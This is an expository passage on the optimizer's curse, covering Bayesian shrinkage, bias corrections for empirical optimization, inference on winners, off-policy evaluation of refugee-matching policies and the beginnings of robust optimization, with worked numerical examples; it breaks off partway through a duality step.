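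At the top of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so a small step to either side barely changes the height. More precisely, suppose the objective's curvature is at least μ everywhere, and the input error changes the slope at the chosen plan by at most ε. The plan is then at most ε/μ away from the best one and loses at most

ε² / (2μ).

For the shop, μ and ε are both 20, so the limit is $10, exactly what it lost by choosing the wrong price. The error in its forecast was about a hundred times larger. The shop expected to earn $26,010 but earned $24,990, so its postdecision disappointment was $1,020.

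The bound also explains why near-duplicate assets can cause large losses. Swapping one asset for a near-copy hardly changes the objective, so the curvature μ in that direction is tiny and the possible loss is large. In the portfolio example, the extra variance, Ak², depends on the square of the error, but A grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

A squared-error rule applies even to LQG control. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied controllers designed as if a model fitted to data were exactly right. Once the error in the model's parameters is small enough, the extra cost is at most a constant times the square of the error. Four times as much data typically halves the error, which cuts this limit to a quarter. An earlier, more cautious design has a weaker limit, proportional to the error itself, but that limit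 holds for larger errors.

This is compatible with Doyle's result because both the constant and the meaning of "small enough" depend on the system. The rule can't hold for the controller with a 1% margin when the system responds 2% too strongly. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum extra cost for any method that learns a controller from a fixed dataset. This minimum depends on how sharply the cost rises when the design uses the wrong parameters, and on how precisely the data determine the correct ones. Fragile systems, including one modelled on Doyle's example, can therefore need far more data.

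### How to tell the cases apart

A planner can start by checking whether the uncertain input appears in a constraint. If it does, the planner can multiply the size of each uncertain term by its possible percentage error and add up the results. If the total is less than the slack, errors of that size can't break the constraint. For constraint 372, the total is 105 and the slack is zero, so such errors could violate the constraint by as much as 105.

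An input that affects only the objective is usually less dangerous. At a smooth interior optimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, though near-duplicate options can make the loss large. At a corner, a small error may cause no loss compared with the best plan. For example, if Drug I sells for 2% less than the drug company assumed, making only Drug I is still the best plan.

A complicated plan is easier to test by changing the inputs and recalculating. The planner should keep the original plan fixed, check whether it still satisfies the constraints, and compare its value with that of the best plan under the new inputs. Solving the problem again and looking only at how much the plan changes can be misleading, because the weights of two nearly identical assets may shift widely with little effect on the plan's value.

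The changes also have to be as large as the errors that might occur. Doyle's controller with the 1% margin would pass a test in which the system responds 0.5% too strongly and fail one at 1.5%. Testing several sizes helps reveal such a threshold. When the error doubles, the loss roughly quadruples at a smooth optimum, and the shortfall in a linear constraint with no slack doubles. If the loss rises much faster than that, the plan may be close to a point where it stops working.

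## How large a discount does Bayes' rule give?

A planner can counter the optimizer's curse with shrinkage, which means moving each estimate towards what similar plans are usually worth, and moving noisy estimates further than precise ones. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to work out how far to move each estimate, and call the approach "disciplined skepticism".

### The formula

The planner needs a prior distribution, which describes what a plan is likely to be worth before anyone has analysed it. Suppose the true values of plans of this kind follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The estimate from the analysis equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

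The variance of the estimates is then s² + σ², of which only s² comes from real differences between plans. So if an estimate is some distance above m, on average only a fraction s² / (s² + σ²) of that distance is real. With normal distributions the fraction is the same at every distance. Calling it α gives

posterior mean = m + α × (estimate − m), where α = 1 / (1 + (σ/s)²).

The posterior mean is the plan's expected value given both the prior and the estimate. α is 0.8 if the noise is half as large as the spread of true values, and 0.2 if it is twice as large.

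Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and a company is comparing two of them:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 160 | 130 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 40 | 10 |
| α | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Posterior mean | 112 | 124 |

Plan A looked better than Plan B by 30 before the discount but looks worse by 12 after it. The probability that B is better is about 73%. A's estimate would have to exceed 220 for A to overtake B.

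### Why the expected disappointment goes away

The proof of the optimizer's curse held the true values fixed and averaged over the errors. But a planner making a choice knows the estimates, not the true values. Smith and Winkler conclude that the planner should use the expected true values given the estimates, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

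Let post(i) be the posterior mean of option i given all the estimates. By definition, E[true(i) | estimates] = post(i) for every option. The planner picks the option c with the highest posterior mean. Since c depends only on the estimates, it is fixed once they are known, and so

E[true(c) | estimates] = post(c).

Expected disappointment is therefore zero for any set of estimates.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, a post by the blogger titotal, tests the discount by simulating a charity evaluator that chooses among 30 programmes. The programmes' true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half the programmes were well studied, and their estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 50 lives. The other half were speculative, with a standard deviation of 200. Without a discount, the evaluator chose a speculative programme 93% of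 the time. By the formula, the best-looking speculative programme is estimated to save about 388 lives on average but saves only 78, while the best-looking well-studied one is estimated to save 194 and saves 155. With the discount, the evaluator chose a well-studied programme 90% of the time and saved more lives on average than it would have by always favouring either group.

Choosing between plans by their adjusted figures doesn't bring back the curse, because the posterior mean already allows for the positive errors that selection favours. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted figures are just new uncertain estimates, so the same problem starts again. Plan B's posterior mean of 124 does still have a standard deviation of about 9, but uncertainty alone doesn't cause the curse.

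The objection is also right in that the result is an average over all the true values the prior allows. If ten plans are all worth exactly 100, the winner's posterior mean will still be above 100. In other cases the winner will be worth more than its posterior mean. The two kinds of error balance only if the prior and the noise level are right, and those are usually estimates too.

### When the discount changes the decision

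If every plan has the same prior and equally noisy estimates, α is the same for all of them and the ranking can't change. Suppose three plans have estimates of 160, 150 and 130, each with noise of 40. Their posterior means are 112, 110 and 106. The first plan is still the best, but the company should budget for 112 instead of 160. If the company knows its current plan is worth 120, it should keep that plan, even though all three estimates are higher.

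The ranking can change when the noise differs between plans, as it did for A and B, or when the plans come from groups with different priors. A noisier group doesn't always need a larger discount. As titotal points out, α depends on the ratio of noise to real variation, so a group with twice the noise and twice the spread of true values has the same α.

Applying the formula to each plan separately can also discount too much when plans share an error. If two development plans for an oil field have estimates of 160 and 130 and exactly the same error, the true difference between them is 30, but separate discounts with α = 0.2 would shrink it to 6. Smith and Winkler's general method avoids this by using a joint distribution for all the plans and errors.

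### Why a longer search needs no extra penalty

The best of a thousand plans should get a larger discount than the best of ten, and the formula already gives it one because its estimate is usually higher. With a prior mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 for both the prior and the noise, α is 0.5. The highest of ten estimates then averages about 144, and the average discount is 22. The highest of a thousand averages about 192, and the average discount is 46. For a given prior and noise level, the discount depends only on the estimate, so an estimate of 150 is reduced by 25 whether it is the highest of ten or of a thousand.

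Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a posterior distribution is the same whether someone chose the quantity before or after seeing the data. Senn (2008) checked this with simulated drug tests in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*. Each run had ten compounds, and the noise was twice the spread of their true potencies, so α was 0.2. Senn recorded a random compound in half of the 1,000 runs and the one with the highest estimate in the other half. The slope of the line relating true values to estimates was 0.19 for the random compounds and 0.20 for the winners.

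Senn explains that knowing the prior exactly is like having already measured a huge number of compounds with enormous samples, so the results for nine more would add almost nothing. In practice nobody has that much information, which is why the argument can fail.

**Errors in α.** If the planner uses the wrong α, the forecast for the chosen plan is too high by

(α used − correct α) × (estimate − m).

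Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 40 but the planner thinks it is 20. With a prior standard deviation of 20, the planner uses α = 0.5 when the correct value is 0.2. On average, the forecast is then about 21 too high for the best of ten plans, 43 too high for the best of a thousand, and 65 too high for the best of a million. Overstating the spread of true values has the same effect. An error in the prior mean is less dangerous in a long search because it shifts the forecast by (1 − α) times the error, however many plans there are.

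Dawid made a similar point in a comment published under *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013). He wrote that when the analyst selects what to study by optimizing, the sensitivity of the answer to the prior "can be enormously inflated". A very wide prior removes the protection that Bayes' rule gives here, though it may seem like a neutral choice. With a prior standard deviation of 400 and noise of 40, α is 0.99, so the estimate is barely reduced.

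Understating the noise for only one plan can also change which plan is chosen. If plan A's analysts claim noise of 10 instead of 40, plan A's posterior mean becomes 148 and it beats plan B, although its expected value is still 112.

The usual discount is still correct if an analyst evaluates ten unrelated plans and shows the company only the best, but it is too small if the analyst evaluates one plan ten times and shows only the highest result. If each evaluation has noise of 20, the same as the prior standard deviation, the highest of the ten results is about 31 too high on average, and the usual discount removes only half of that error. If the company saw all ten results, it could average them and reduce the noise to about 6.

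*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for online experiments at Meta. A Bayesian estimate needs no adjustment for selection if the company tests many different product changes and launches the successful ones, but it does need one if the company tests a single change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests.

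Hidden results from related plans matter too. Senn considers compounds from one chemical family whose average potency is unknown, so each compound's result is also evidence about the others. In one example, a compound with an estimate of 3 has a posterior mean of 2 if nobody has tested a relative. Suppose relatives are tested and their estimates average 1. If all members of the family are equally potent, the posterior mean falls to 1.6 with one relative and to about 1.0 with 99. If potency varies widely within the family, 99 relatives can instead raise the posterior mean slightly, to about 2.2. Leaving out the relatives can make a forecast much too high or slightly too low.

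### Where the prior comes from

A company that has kept its forecasts and later measured the results can use this record to estimate both how much plans of a certain kind differ and how noisy its analyses are. It has to include unsuccessful plans in these estimates, and it often has no results for plans it rejected.

The prior can also come from the current set of estimates, an approach called empirical Bayes. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a version that uses the average estimate as the prior mean. It estimates the variance of the true values by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the estimates. Suppose the estimates for ten plans have a standard deviation of 50 and the noise is known to have a standard deviation of 40. The variance of the true values is then about 2,500 − 1,600 = 900, which gives a prior standard deviation of 30 and an α of 0.36.

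Berman and colleagues warn that this calculation is unreliable when there are few plans. With ten plans, α is 0.36, but moving the estimated variance by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 0 to 0.57. With 100 plans, the range is 0.25 to 0.44. The method can also discount too heavily when one plan really is far better than the rest, because it treats part of that plan's lead as noise.

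Hierarchical Bayes also treats the prior's mean and spread as uncertain and estimates them together with the plans' values. Gelman used it with Rogard and Lu in their 2007 paper on decision trees. The method suits a plan made up of many small choices, because each choice provides evidence about the others. In the earlier example of 1,000 choices, where each estimate had an error of $1,000, the differences between paired estimates should have a standard deviation of about $1,414 if the paired options are equally good. A planner who sees that figure can conclude that the paired options differ little in value and remove most of the excess from the forecast. Gelman reports that the 2007 paper has had only three citations in almost 20 years, and he considers Smith and Winkler's paper the better of the two.

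Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage on 167 Meta experiments that the company had later repeated with new participants. They shrank the original estimates using a prior based on past experiments, then compared both the raw and shrunken estimates with the results of the repeats. An ordinary discount, which uses a single prior spread for all experiments, had an average error 12% lower than the raw estimates. A second version, which discounts extreme results less, had an average error 21% lower. The repeats are also noisy, so these figures probably understate how much closer shrinkage brought the estimates to the true effects.

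The second version helps when a few product changes have unusually large effects. If the prior mean is 0 and the prior spread and the noise are both 1, the ordinary discount cuts estimates of 3 and 10 to 1.5 and 5. The second version cuts them to about 2.1 and 9.6. In simulations with many extreme true effects, the ordinary discount could do worse than no discount.

In the model of Denrell and colleagues, by contrast, the errors were occasionally enormous and the true values were not, so extreme results deserved extra suspicion. Estimates alone can't always distinguish the two cases, but repeating an experiment can.

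### GiveWell's discount for deworming

GiveWell, which recommends charities, applies a large discount to deworming, the mass treatment of children for parasitic worms. The evidence that deworming raises people's later incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment, which found a gain of about 10%. In *Context on deworming replicability adjustment* (2020), GiveWell justifies the discount by citing the lack of other good evidence, the surprising size of the effect and the absence of a clear mechanism.

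titotal wrote in February 2026 that GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13, which reduces a 10% gain to 1.3%. If the prior mean is zero, this is equivalent to assuming that the noise is about 2.6 times as large as the spread of true effects. GiveWell calls its approach an informal Bayesian adjustment, and it doesn't simply put two known numbers into the formula. In a later update, it started from a prior and revised it using follow-ups after 10, 15 and 20 years. It then took off another 10% because the benefit may fade over time.

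GiveWell uses the same 13% factor for all deworming programmes, so the factor can change how they compare with other kinds of aid but not how they rank against each other. A separate adjustment accounts for how common and severe worm infections are in each area. Infections were unusually widespread during the original experiment, partly because of El Niño. This second adjustment isn't shrinkage, because even a perfectly measured effect would need correcting before being applied somewhere with fewer worms.

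In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says that such skeptical adjustments already deal with most of the optimizer's curse, but admits that it hasn't made them consistently. titotal agrees that another penalty on top of the 0.13 would partly count the same problem twice, but objects that GiveWell assesses each programme in isolation and ignores the selection that follows. Dawid's argument implies that assessing programmes in isolation is fine if they are unrelated and each discount is right. titotal's other criticism is harder to answer, because a programme whose estimate is still much noisier than another's after careful study needs a larger discount, and GiveWell may not be giving it one. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues that a Bayesian adjustment might change the rank of New Incentives, one of GiveWell's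 top charities.

GiveWell has also removed deworming from its list of top charities because deworming's effects are too uncertain, according to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*. For that list, GiveWell prefers a high chance of a significant benefit to a small chance of an enormous one. This preference penalizes uncertainty beyond the Bayesian discount. A correct posterior mean already allows for noise in the evidence, so a planner who cares only about expected value has no reason to penalize the remaining uncertainty.

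### Is the prior arbitrary?

Christian Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, agrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the curse is a serious problem for charities. But he considers the Bayesian remedy unrealistic in many of the cases where charities need it most, because nobody has the data to justify a particular prior. He thinks that expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities can be a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a messy problem with a neat formal one that leaves out what made it difficult.

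titotal raises a similar difficulty. Estimating the spread of true effects requires good measurements of many programmes, but the programmes with good measurements are the ones that need the discount least.

But a planner who refuses to choose a prior and takes the raw estimates at face value acts as if α were 1, which assumes that true values vary enormously compared with the noise. For most kinds of plan, that assumption is harder to defend than a rough guess at the prior. Smith suggests favouring options that look good under several different models. This can expose an estimate that depends on one doubtful assumption, but the planner is still selecting, and the option that looks good under the most models may also owe part of its success to luck.

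The planner may not need a precise prior either. With a prior mean of 100, plan B beats plan A for any prior standard deviation below about 37, so two analysts who set it at 15 and 30 will make different forecasts but choose the same plan. With a prior standard deviation of 20, B beats A for any prior mean below 120.

Smith's objection matters most when reasonable priors lead to different choices. If some analysts think such plans are typically worth 90 and others think 140, the formula can't settle which group is right. Better evidence about plan A would make their disagreement matter less. With only the original estimate, the prior mean gets 80% of the weight in A's posterior mean. A second, independent estimate with noise of 10 would reduce that weight to 19%.

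## Can data show how much a plan is oversold?

Analysts who can't agree on a prior can try to measure the overestimate from data. This is easiest when their records show how every plan would have performed, as records of daily demand do, and much harder when the records show only the results of past decisions.

### The forecast that promises 90 and costs 110

Empirical optimization, also called sample average approximation, means choosing the plan that does best on average over the observed data. Suppose a shop forecasts tomorrow's demand and is penalized by the square of its error. Daily demand has a variance of 100, and the shop has records for 10 days. The forecast with the lowest average penalty on those days is the average demand over them.

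If the shop knew the true mean, it would forecast that and get the lowest possible average penalty, 100. The average of 10 days varies around the true mean with a variance of 100/10 = 10, which raises tomorrow's expected penalty to 110. On the 10 recorded days, however, the sample average fits better than the true mean does, because the shop chose it to fit them. This lowers the average penalty on those days by 10, so the shop expects a penalty of 90 tomorrow when the true expected penalty is 110.

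The same thing happens in general because of Jensen's inequality, which concerns averages of curved functions. Let est(x) be the average cost of plan x in the data, and c the plan with the lowest est(x). The minimum of several numbers is a concave function of them, and the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the averages. So

E[min est(x)] ≤ min E[est(x)] = min true(x) ≤ E[true(c)].

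For the shop, the three values are 90, 100 and 110. With 1,000 days of data, it would expect 99.9 and pay 100.1. The proof is the same as for the optimizer's curse, with the signs flipped for costs, and it also covers an infinite range of plans.

### Scoring a plan on new data

Held-out evaluation means scoring a plan on data that played no part in choosing it. The shop could base its forecast on five days and score it on the other five. The score would be right on average, but a forecast based on five days is worse than one based on all 10, so both the score and the true cost would be 120. If the shop then recalculated its forecast from all 10 days, it would pay 110, and the score of 120 would overstate its cost.

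Cross-validation wastes less data. In the five-fold version, the shop sets aside two days, makes a forecast from the other eight and scores it on those two, then repeats this until it has set aside every day once. The average score is 112.5. Setting aside one day at a time gives 111.1, which is closer to 110, but the shop has to solve its problem 10 times. With 100,000 observations and a difficult problem, solving it once per observation is rarely practical.

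Held-out data also loses its value if the planner uses it to choose a plan. A company that scores 20 plans on the same held-out data and picks the best one faces the optimizer's curse again.

### Calculating the correction

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a correction that uses all the data and requires solving the problem only once. Their estimate of a plan's cost is

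average cost in the data − (1/n²) × Σ gᵢ · IFᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of observation i's cost at the chosen plan, and IFᵢ, the influence function, measures how strongly that observation affects the plan. Observation i moves the plan by about IFᵢ/n, usually in the direction that lowers its own cost. The formula adds these reductions back because future observations will not have influenced the plan.

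For the shop, an observation that lies a distance d above the forecast has an influence of d and a slope of −2d. The correction is therefore 2/n times the average squared distance, or 0.2 × 90 = 18 on average, which raises the estimate from 90 to 108. The exact correction would be 20, but the shop has to estimate the variance from the same 10 days. The remaining error shrinks quickly with more data. With 100 days, the corrected estimate averages 100.98, against a true value of 101.

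For a smooth problem with one decision and no constraints, the correction is the variance of the slope divided by the product of n and the curvature. A nearly flat objective, like the one that made near-duplicate assets dangerous, therefore also produces an especially optimistic forecast. Constraints reduce the bias because they limit how much the plan can adjust to the data. The Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models, is a special case in which the correction is the number of parameters divided by n.

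The criterion estimates the average true cost over all the datasets the planner might have drawn, not the true cost of the planner's actual plan. It removes the bias but not the noise. If demand follows a bell curve, the shop's average penalty over 10 days has a standard deviation of about 42, so a correction of 18 is a poor guide to the error in any one forecast.

The correction is more useful for comparing methods, because without it, the method that fits the data most closely always scores best. Iyengar and colleagues tested this on a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations. Plain empirical optimization had the best uncorrected score, although a more cautious version was better. The corrected scores identified the right degree of caution.

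This approach can also help separate noise from misspecification. If the planner has fitted a distribution to the data, it can calculate the corrected cost from both the observations and the fitted distribution. A large gap between the two results suggests that the distribution has the wrong form.

The formula needs a smooth objective with some curvature. A linear problem like the drug company's has no curvature, so the planner would first have to replace it with a smoothed approximation.

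### An interval for the winner

When a company tests a few options and picks the winner, the usual confidence interval for that winner is too optimistic. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, a standard 95% interval around the highest estimate contains the true value only 78% of the time with ten options and 8% of the time with 100.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, correct this upward bias without a prior. Their conditional method accounts for the fact that the winner's estimate must have exceeded the runner-up's. It finds the true value at which a winning estimate would be equally likely to fall above or below the one observed. The corrected estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

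Suppose the winner's estimate is 130 and every estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 10. The correction then depends on how close the runner-up came:

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 100 | 130 |
| 120 | 127 |
| 125 | 119 |
| 129 | 62 |

The last row follows from the method, although it looks absurd. An option worth 62 would almost never get an estimate above 129, but about half of the estimates that did exceed 129 would be below 130. Berman and colleagues point out that when the top options are close, the conditional method can produce infinitely long intervals.

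Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method. It first calculates wide intervals that are likely to contain the true values of all the options at once, then makes the conditional correction assuming that the winner's true value lies inside its wide interval. This prevents extreme corrections in close contests. The drawback, according to Zrnic and Fithian (2024) in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, is that the hybrid interval never quite matches the ordinary one, even when one option is far ahead.

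Correcting for selection can change a practical conclusion. *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) examines how much a charity should ask past donors to give. The second-best policy was to ask for 25% more than a donor's highest previous gift. After the correction, there was no longer enough evidence that this policy worked.

These methods assume that the estimate for each option is unbiased. That is reasonable if a company runs a randomized test and plans to give everyone the same treatment. It is much less reasonable if the company wants to choose treatments person by person, because it then needs a model to predict how each person would respond to each treatment.

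### Gains where none were possible

A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each person. Past records don't show how a person would have done under a different treatment, so researchers often predict this with a model. They use the predictions to choose a policy, then use the same predictions to calculate how much the policy would help.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) surveys papers in the journal *Management Science*. A keyword search for 2015 to 2024 returned 875 papers. GPT-5.2 screened the titles and abstracts, and the researchers read 111 of the papers in full. They found 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement. All but two judged the improvement with model predictions, and 35 of those 53 used exactly the same model to choose the decision and to judge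 it. Twenty-five defended their results by pointing to the model's accuracy. Only nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of these intervals accounted for the optimization. The survey shows that the usual method can't confirm the reported gains, but it doesn't show that the gains are false.

To find out how wrong the method can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a task in which no policy could help. They based it on a 2018 study by Bansak and colleagues, which proposed using an algorithm to choose where in the United States to settle refugees so that more of them would find work. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding a job was the average of a personal score and a location score. Suppose two refugees have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and two locations have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. One assignment gives job chances of 0.55 and 0.15, and the other gives 0.35 and 0.35.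 The expected number of jobs is 0.70 in both cases. As long as every location is full, this total is the same however the agency assigns people.

The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign another 1,000 to 43 locations, and repeated the test 250 times. With the type of model used in the 2018 study, predicted employment rose by around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Two other types of model predicted smaller gains. The results show that the method can predict a large gain whether or not one exists, though Bastani and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the published policies ineffective.

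### Why a second sample may not help

One remedy is to split the data, choose the policy with a model trained on one half, and evaluate it with a model trained on the other. This works if the second model's errors are pure noise, because the policy can't have exploited noise in data that wasn't used to choose it. But if both models make the same systematic errors, the evaluation will repeat the overestimates that the policy exploited. On average, the evaluation is too high by the second model's mean error on the decisions the policy chooses.

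**Misspecification.** Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A researcher has unlimited data on random doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The line explains about 96% of the variation in benefit, but its highest prediction is a benefit of 99.5 at a dose of 1. The optimizer chooses that dose, where the true benefit is 0. Fitting a line to a second sample gives the same prediction, so it doesn't reveal the error.

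This example is adapted from Bastani and colleagues, who acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single dose. But with many personal characteristics and many treatments, rare combinations are far more numerous, and a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about them.

**Regularization.** A more flexible model avoids the straight line's mistake but needs regularization to keep it from fitting noise. Regularization typically pulls the model's coefficients towards zero. Suppose language skills help refugees equally in towns A and B, but nearly all past refugees went to B. The data show that skills help in B, but not whether they help everywhere or only there. Ridge regression, a common method, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations because this keeps both coefficients small.

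The model then predicts that skills matter only half as much in A, and that refugees with weak skills would therefore do better there. If skills follow a standard bell curve and one unit of skill raises the outcome by b, the predicted gain from moving these refugees is about 0.2b per person, but the true gain is zero. The model is still accurate on past data because hardly anyone went to A. Any second sample with the same imbalance gives the same even split and the same false gain.

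A Bayesian discount is right only on average over the situations that its prior allows, so this does not contradict the case for such discounts, even though ridge regression is a form of shrinkage. The ridge penalty implies that an effect specific to one town is as likely as an equally large general effect. The predicted gains would be right on average if that were true of such problems. But if effects specific to one town are usually small, the prior is wrong, and splitting the data does not correct it.

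Resampling the same data repeatedly, a method called bootstrapping, doesn't solve the problem either. In the refugee simulation, it left one type of model at least as biased as before. It reduced the bias of the type used in 2018, but the remaining bias was still large. It removed most of the bias for the third type, but not in some of the other simulations that Bastani and colleagues tried.

### Judging a policy without a model

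Inverse probability weighting evaluates a new policy without using predictions. It uses only the outcomes of people who happened to receive the treatment the new policy would have given them, and it weights each outcome by one divided by their probability of receiving it. If a refugee had a 1 in 43 chance of going to the recommended town, that refugee counts 43 times if they went there and zero times otherwise, which averages out to once.

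For the estimate to be unbiased, past decisions must have been random, with known probabilities, and every treatment that the policy recommends must have had some chance of being chosen. One person's assignment must not affect another's outcome, and the test outcomes must not have been used to choose the policy. If caseworkers sent the most employable refugees to certain towns for reasons missing from the records, the weights can't correct the resulting bias.

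The main drawback is noise. Suppose 1,000 refugees each had an equal chance of going to any of 43 towns. Only about 23 will have gone where the new policy would send them. If about 34% of those 23 found work, the standard error is roughly 10 percentage points. Even a 60% gain in employment, or about 20 points, would barely stand out. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 96,000 refugees.

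A variant called augmented inverse probability weighting starts with a model's predictions, then uses the matched people to measure and remove the model's average error. If the probabilities are known and the model comes from separate data, the estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model is, and a good model makes it less noisy. The model helps less when outcomes are hard to predict, as individual employment is.

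Bastani and colleagues think the problem is worst with what they call "medium data", where there is enough data to train a model that looks accurate and stable but too little to check the plan's gain precisely without a model. The model's estimate of the gain is then large and looks precise, while the unbiased estimate is too noisy to show that the gain is overstated.

### The reply from the refugee researchers

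Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the 2018 research team before publishing it. In response, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, checked their results against real outcomes from the resettlement agency Global Refuge. They say the agency's past assignments were close to random. The table shows the estimated employment gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, for the original assignments and a newer set.

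| | Original assignments | Newer data and models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual employment rate | 33.7% | 34.2% |
| Gain predicted by the model | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Augmented version | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten set-ups, varying the data, the assignment method and the way they estimated the probabilities. They conclude that the winner's curse doesn't explain the original gains. The estimates do support a real benefit, since all are positive and most are statistically significant. One variant of the augmented method gave an interval above zero in all ten set-ups.

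The size of the benefit is much less certain. With plain inverse probability weighting, the estimated gain ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and the interval included zero in four of the ten set-ups. The set-ups also share much of their data, so their results aren't independent. The results are compatible with the gain the model forecast for the original assignments, but also with half that gain.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may have made their forecasts too low. If it pulled the predictions for different towns towards each other, the models could still find good matches while underestimating how good they were. In the example with towns A and B, regularization created a predicted difference that didn't exist in reality. Regularization can therefore make a forecast too high or too low, and a planner can't tell which without real outcomes.

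### Choosing a policy that data can confirm

Since the noise depends on how much a new policy differs from past decisions, a planner can account for it when choosing the policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, look for policies that balance the expected gain against the expected z-score. The z-score is the estimated gain divided by its standard error, and a higher z-score makes the gain more likely to pass a significance test.

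With one treatment and a control group, the method starts from each person's past probability of treatment and shifts it in proportion to τ/η until it reaches 0 or 1. Here τ is the person's expected benefit and η is the variance of the weighted estimate of that benefit, so the probability changes fastest for people with large, predictable benefits. The highest expected z-score is the square root of the sum of τ²/η over everyone. A planner with rough estimates of τ and η can therefore work out in advance whether a dataset could confirm any policy.

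In one example, two people benefit equally from a treatment, but one person's outcomes are ten times as noisy. Treating both gives an expected z-score of about 2. Treating the more predictable person and leaving the other's chance of treatment almost unchanged raises it to about 10. The planner gets much stronger evidence but gives up nearly half of the expected benefit.

Bastani and colleagues applied the method to data from a trial of 22 text messages that reminded pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine. They used about 475,000 patients to train a model and 203,000 to test the policies. The model predicted that sending each patient the best message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. Inverse probability weighting gave an estimate of 3.5%, which was not statistically significant even with that many test patients. A policy from the new method also raised the rate by about 3.5%, but its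 gain was significant at the 95% level. Another policy gained about half as much, and its gain was significant at the 99% level.

The new method gave stronger evidence here, but not more vaccinations. The comparison may also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers appear to have picked these two policies after seeing test results for the whole range, although they advise planners to choose one policy before the test. A simulation of refugee assignment supports the method more clearly. When no assignment could raise employment, none of the method's policies showed a significant gain. When small gains were possible, the method found policies with significant gains, while simply maximizing the model's prediction did not.

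## How does robust optimization protect a plan?

Robust optimization tries to produce a safer plan by changing the problem the solver works on. The planner describes which input values are possible, and the solver looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across all of them. The planner has to set limits on how wrong the inputs can be, but doesn't have to assign probabilities. Testing a plan on new data, by contrast, can show that its value is overstated but doesn't produce a safer plan.

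Robust optimization requires the plan to hold for every input in a specified set, called the uncertainty set. The resulting optimization problem is called the robust counterpart. Ben-Tal and colleagues solve it for the drug company, assuming that the active agent content of raw material 1 is within 0.5% of its nominal value and that of raw material 2 is within 2%. In the worst case, a gram of active agent costs $10,050 from raw material 1 and $10,199 from raw material 2. The robust plan is to buy 878 kg of raw material 1 and make 17,467 packs of Drug I, for a guaranteed profit of $8,295.

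The price of robustness is the nominal value that a planner gives up for this protection, here $525, or 6%. If rich and poor deliveries are equally likely, the robust plan still does better on average. It always earns $8,295, while the nominal plan averages about $7,854.

The basic method assumes that the planner fixes every decision before learning the true inputs and tolerates no constraint violations while those inputs stay inside the uncertainty set. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the set.

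Robust optimization also removes the optimizer's curse when the true inputs lie inside the uncertainty set. Every plan then delivers at least its guaranteed value, so the plan chosen for its highest guarantee can't fall short of that guarantee.

### From infinitely many constraints to a few

An uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the plan has to satisfy infinitely many constraints. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) describes three steps that replace these constraints with a short list.

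Suppose a truck can carry 1,000 kg. In one possible plan, it carries four loads that could be up to 40, 30, 20 and 10 kg heavier than expected. The planner wants the truck to stay within its limit even if any two of the loads are as heavy as possible.

1. **Find the worst case.** The expected weight plus the largest possible excess must be at most 1,000 kg. The excess is 40z₁ + 30z₂ + 20z₃ + 10z₄, where each z is between 0 and 1 and together they add up to at most 2. Its maximum is 70 kg.
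2. **Use duality.** Choose a multiplier q for the limit on the total and a multiplier pⱼ for the limit on each zⱼ, none of them negative. If q + pⱼ is at least as large as load j's possible excess for every j, the total excess can't be more than 2q + p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄. With q = 30, p₁ = 10 and the rest zero, this limit is 70 kg. Duality theory guarantees that the best multipliers always match the true maximum.
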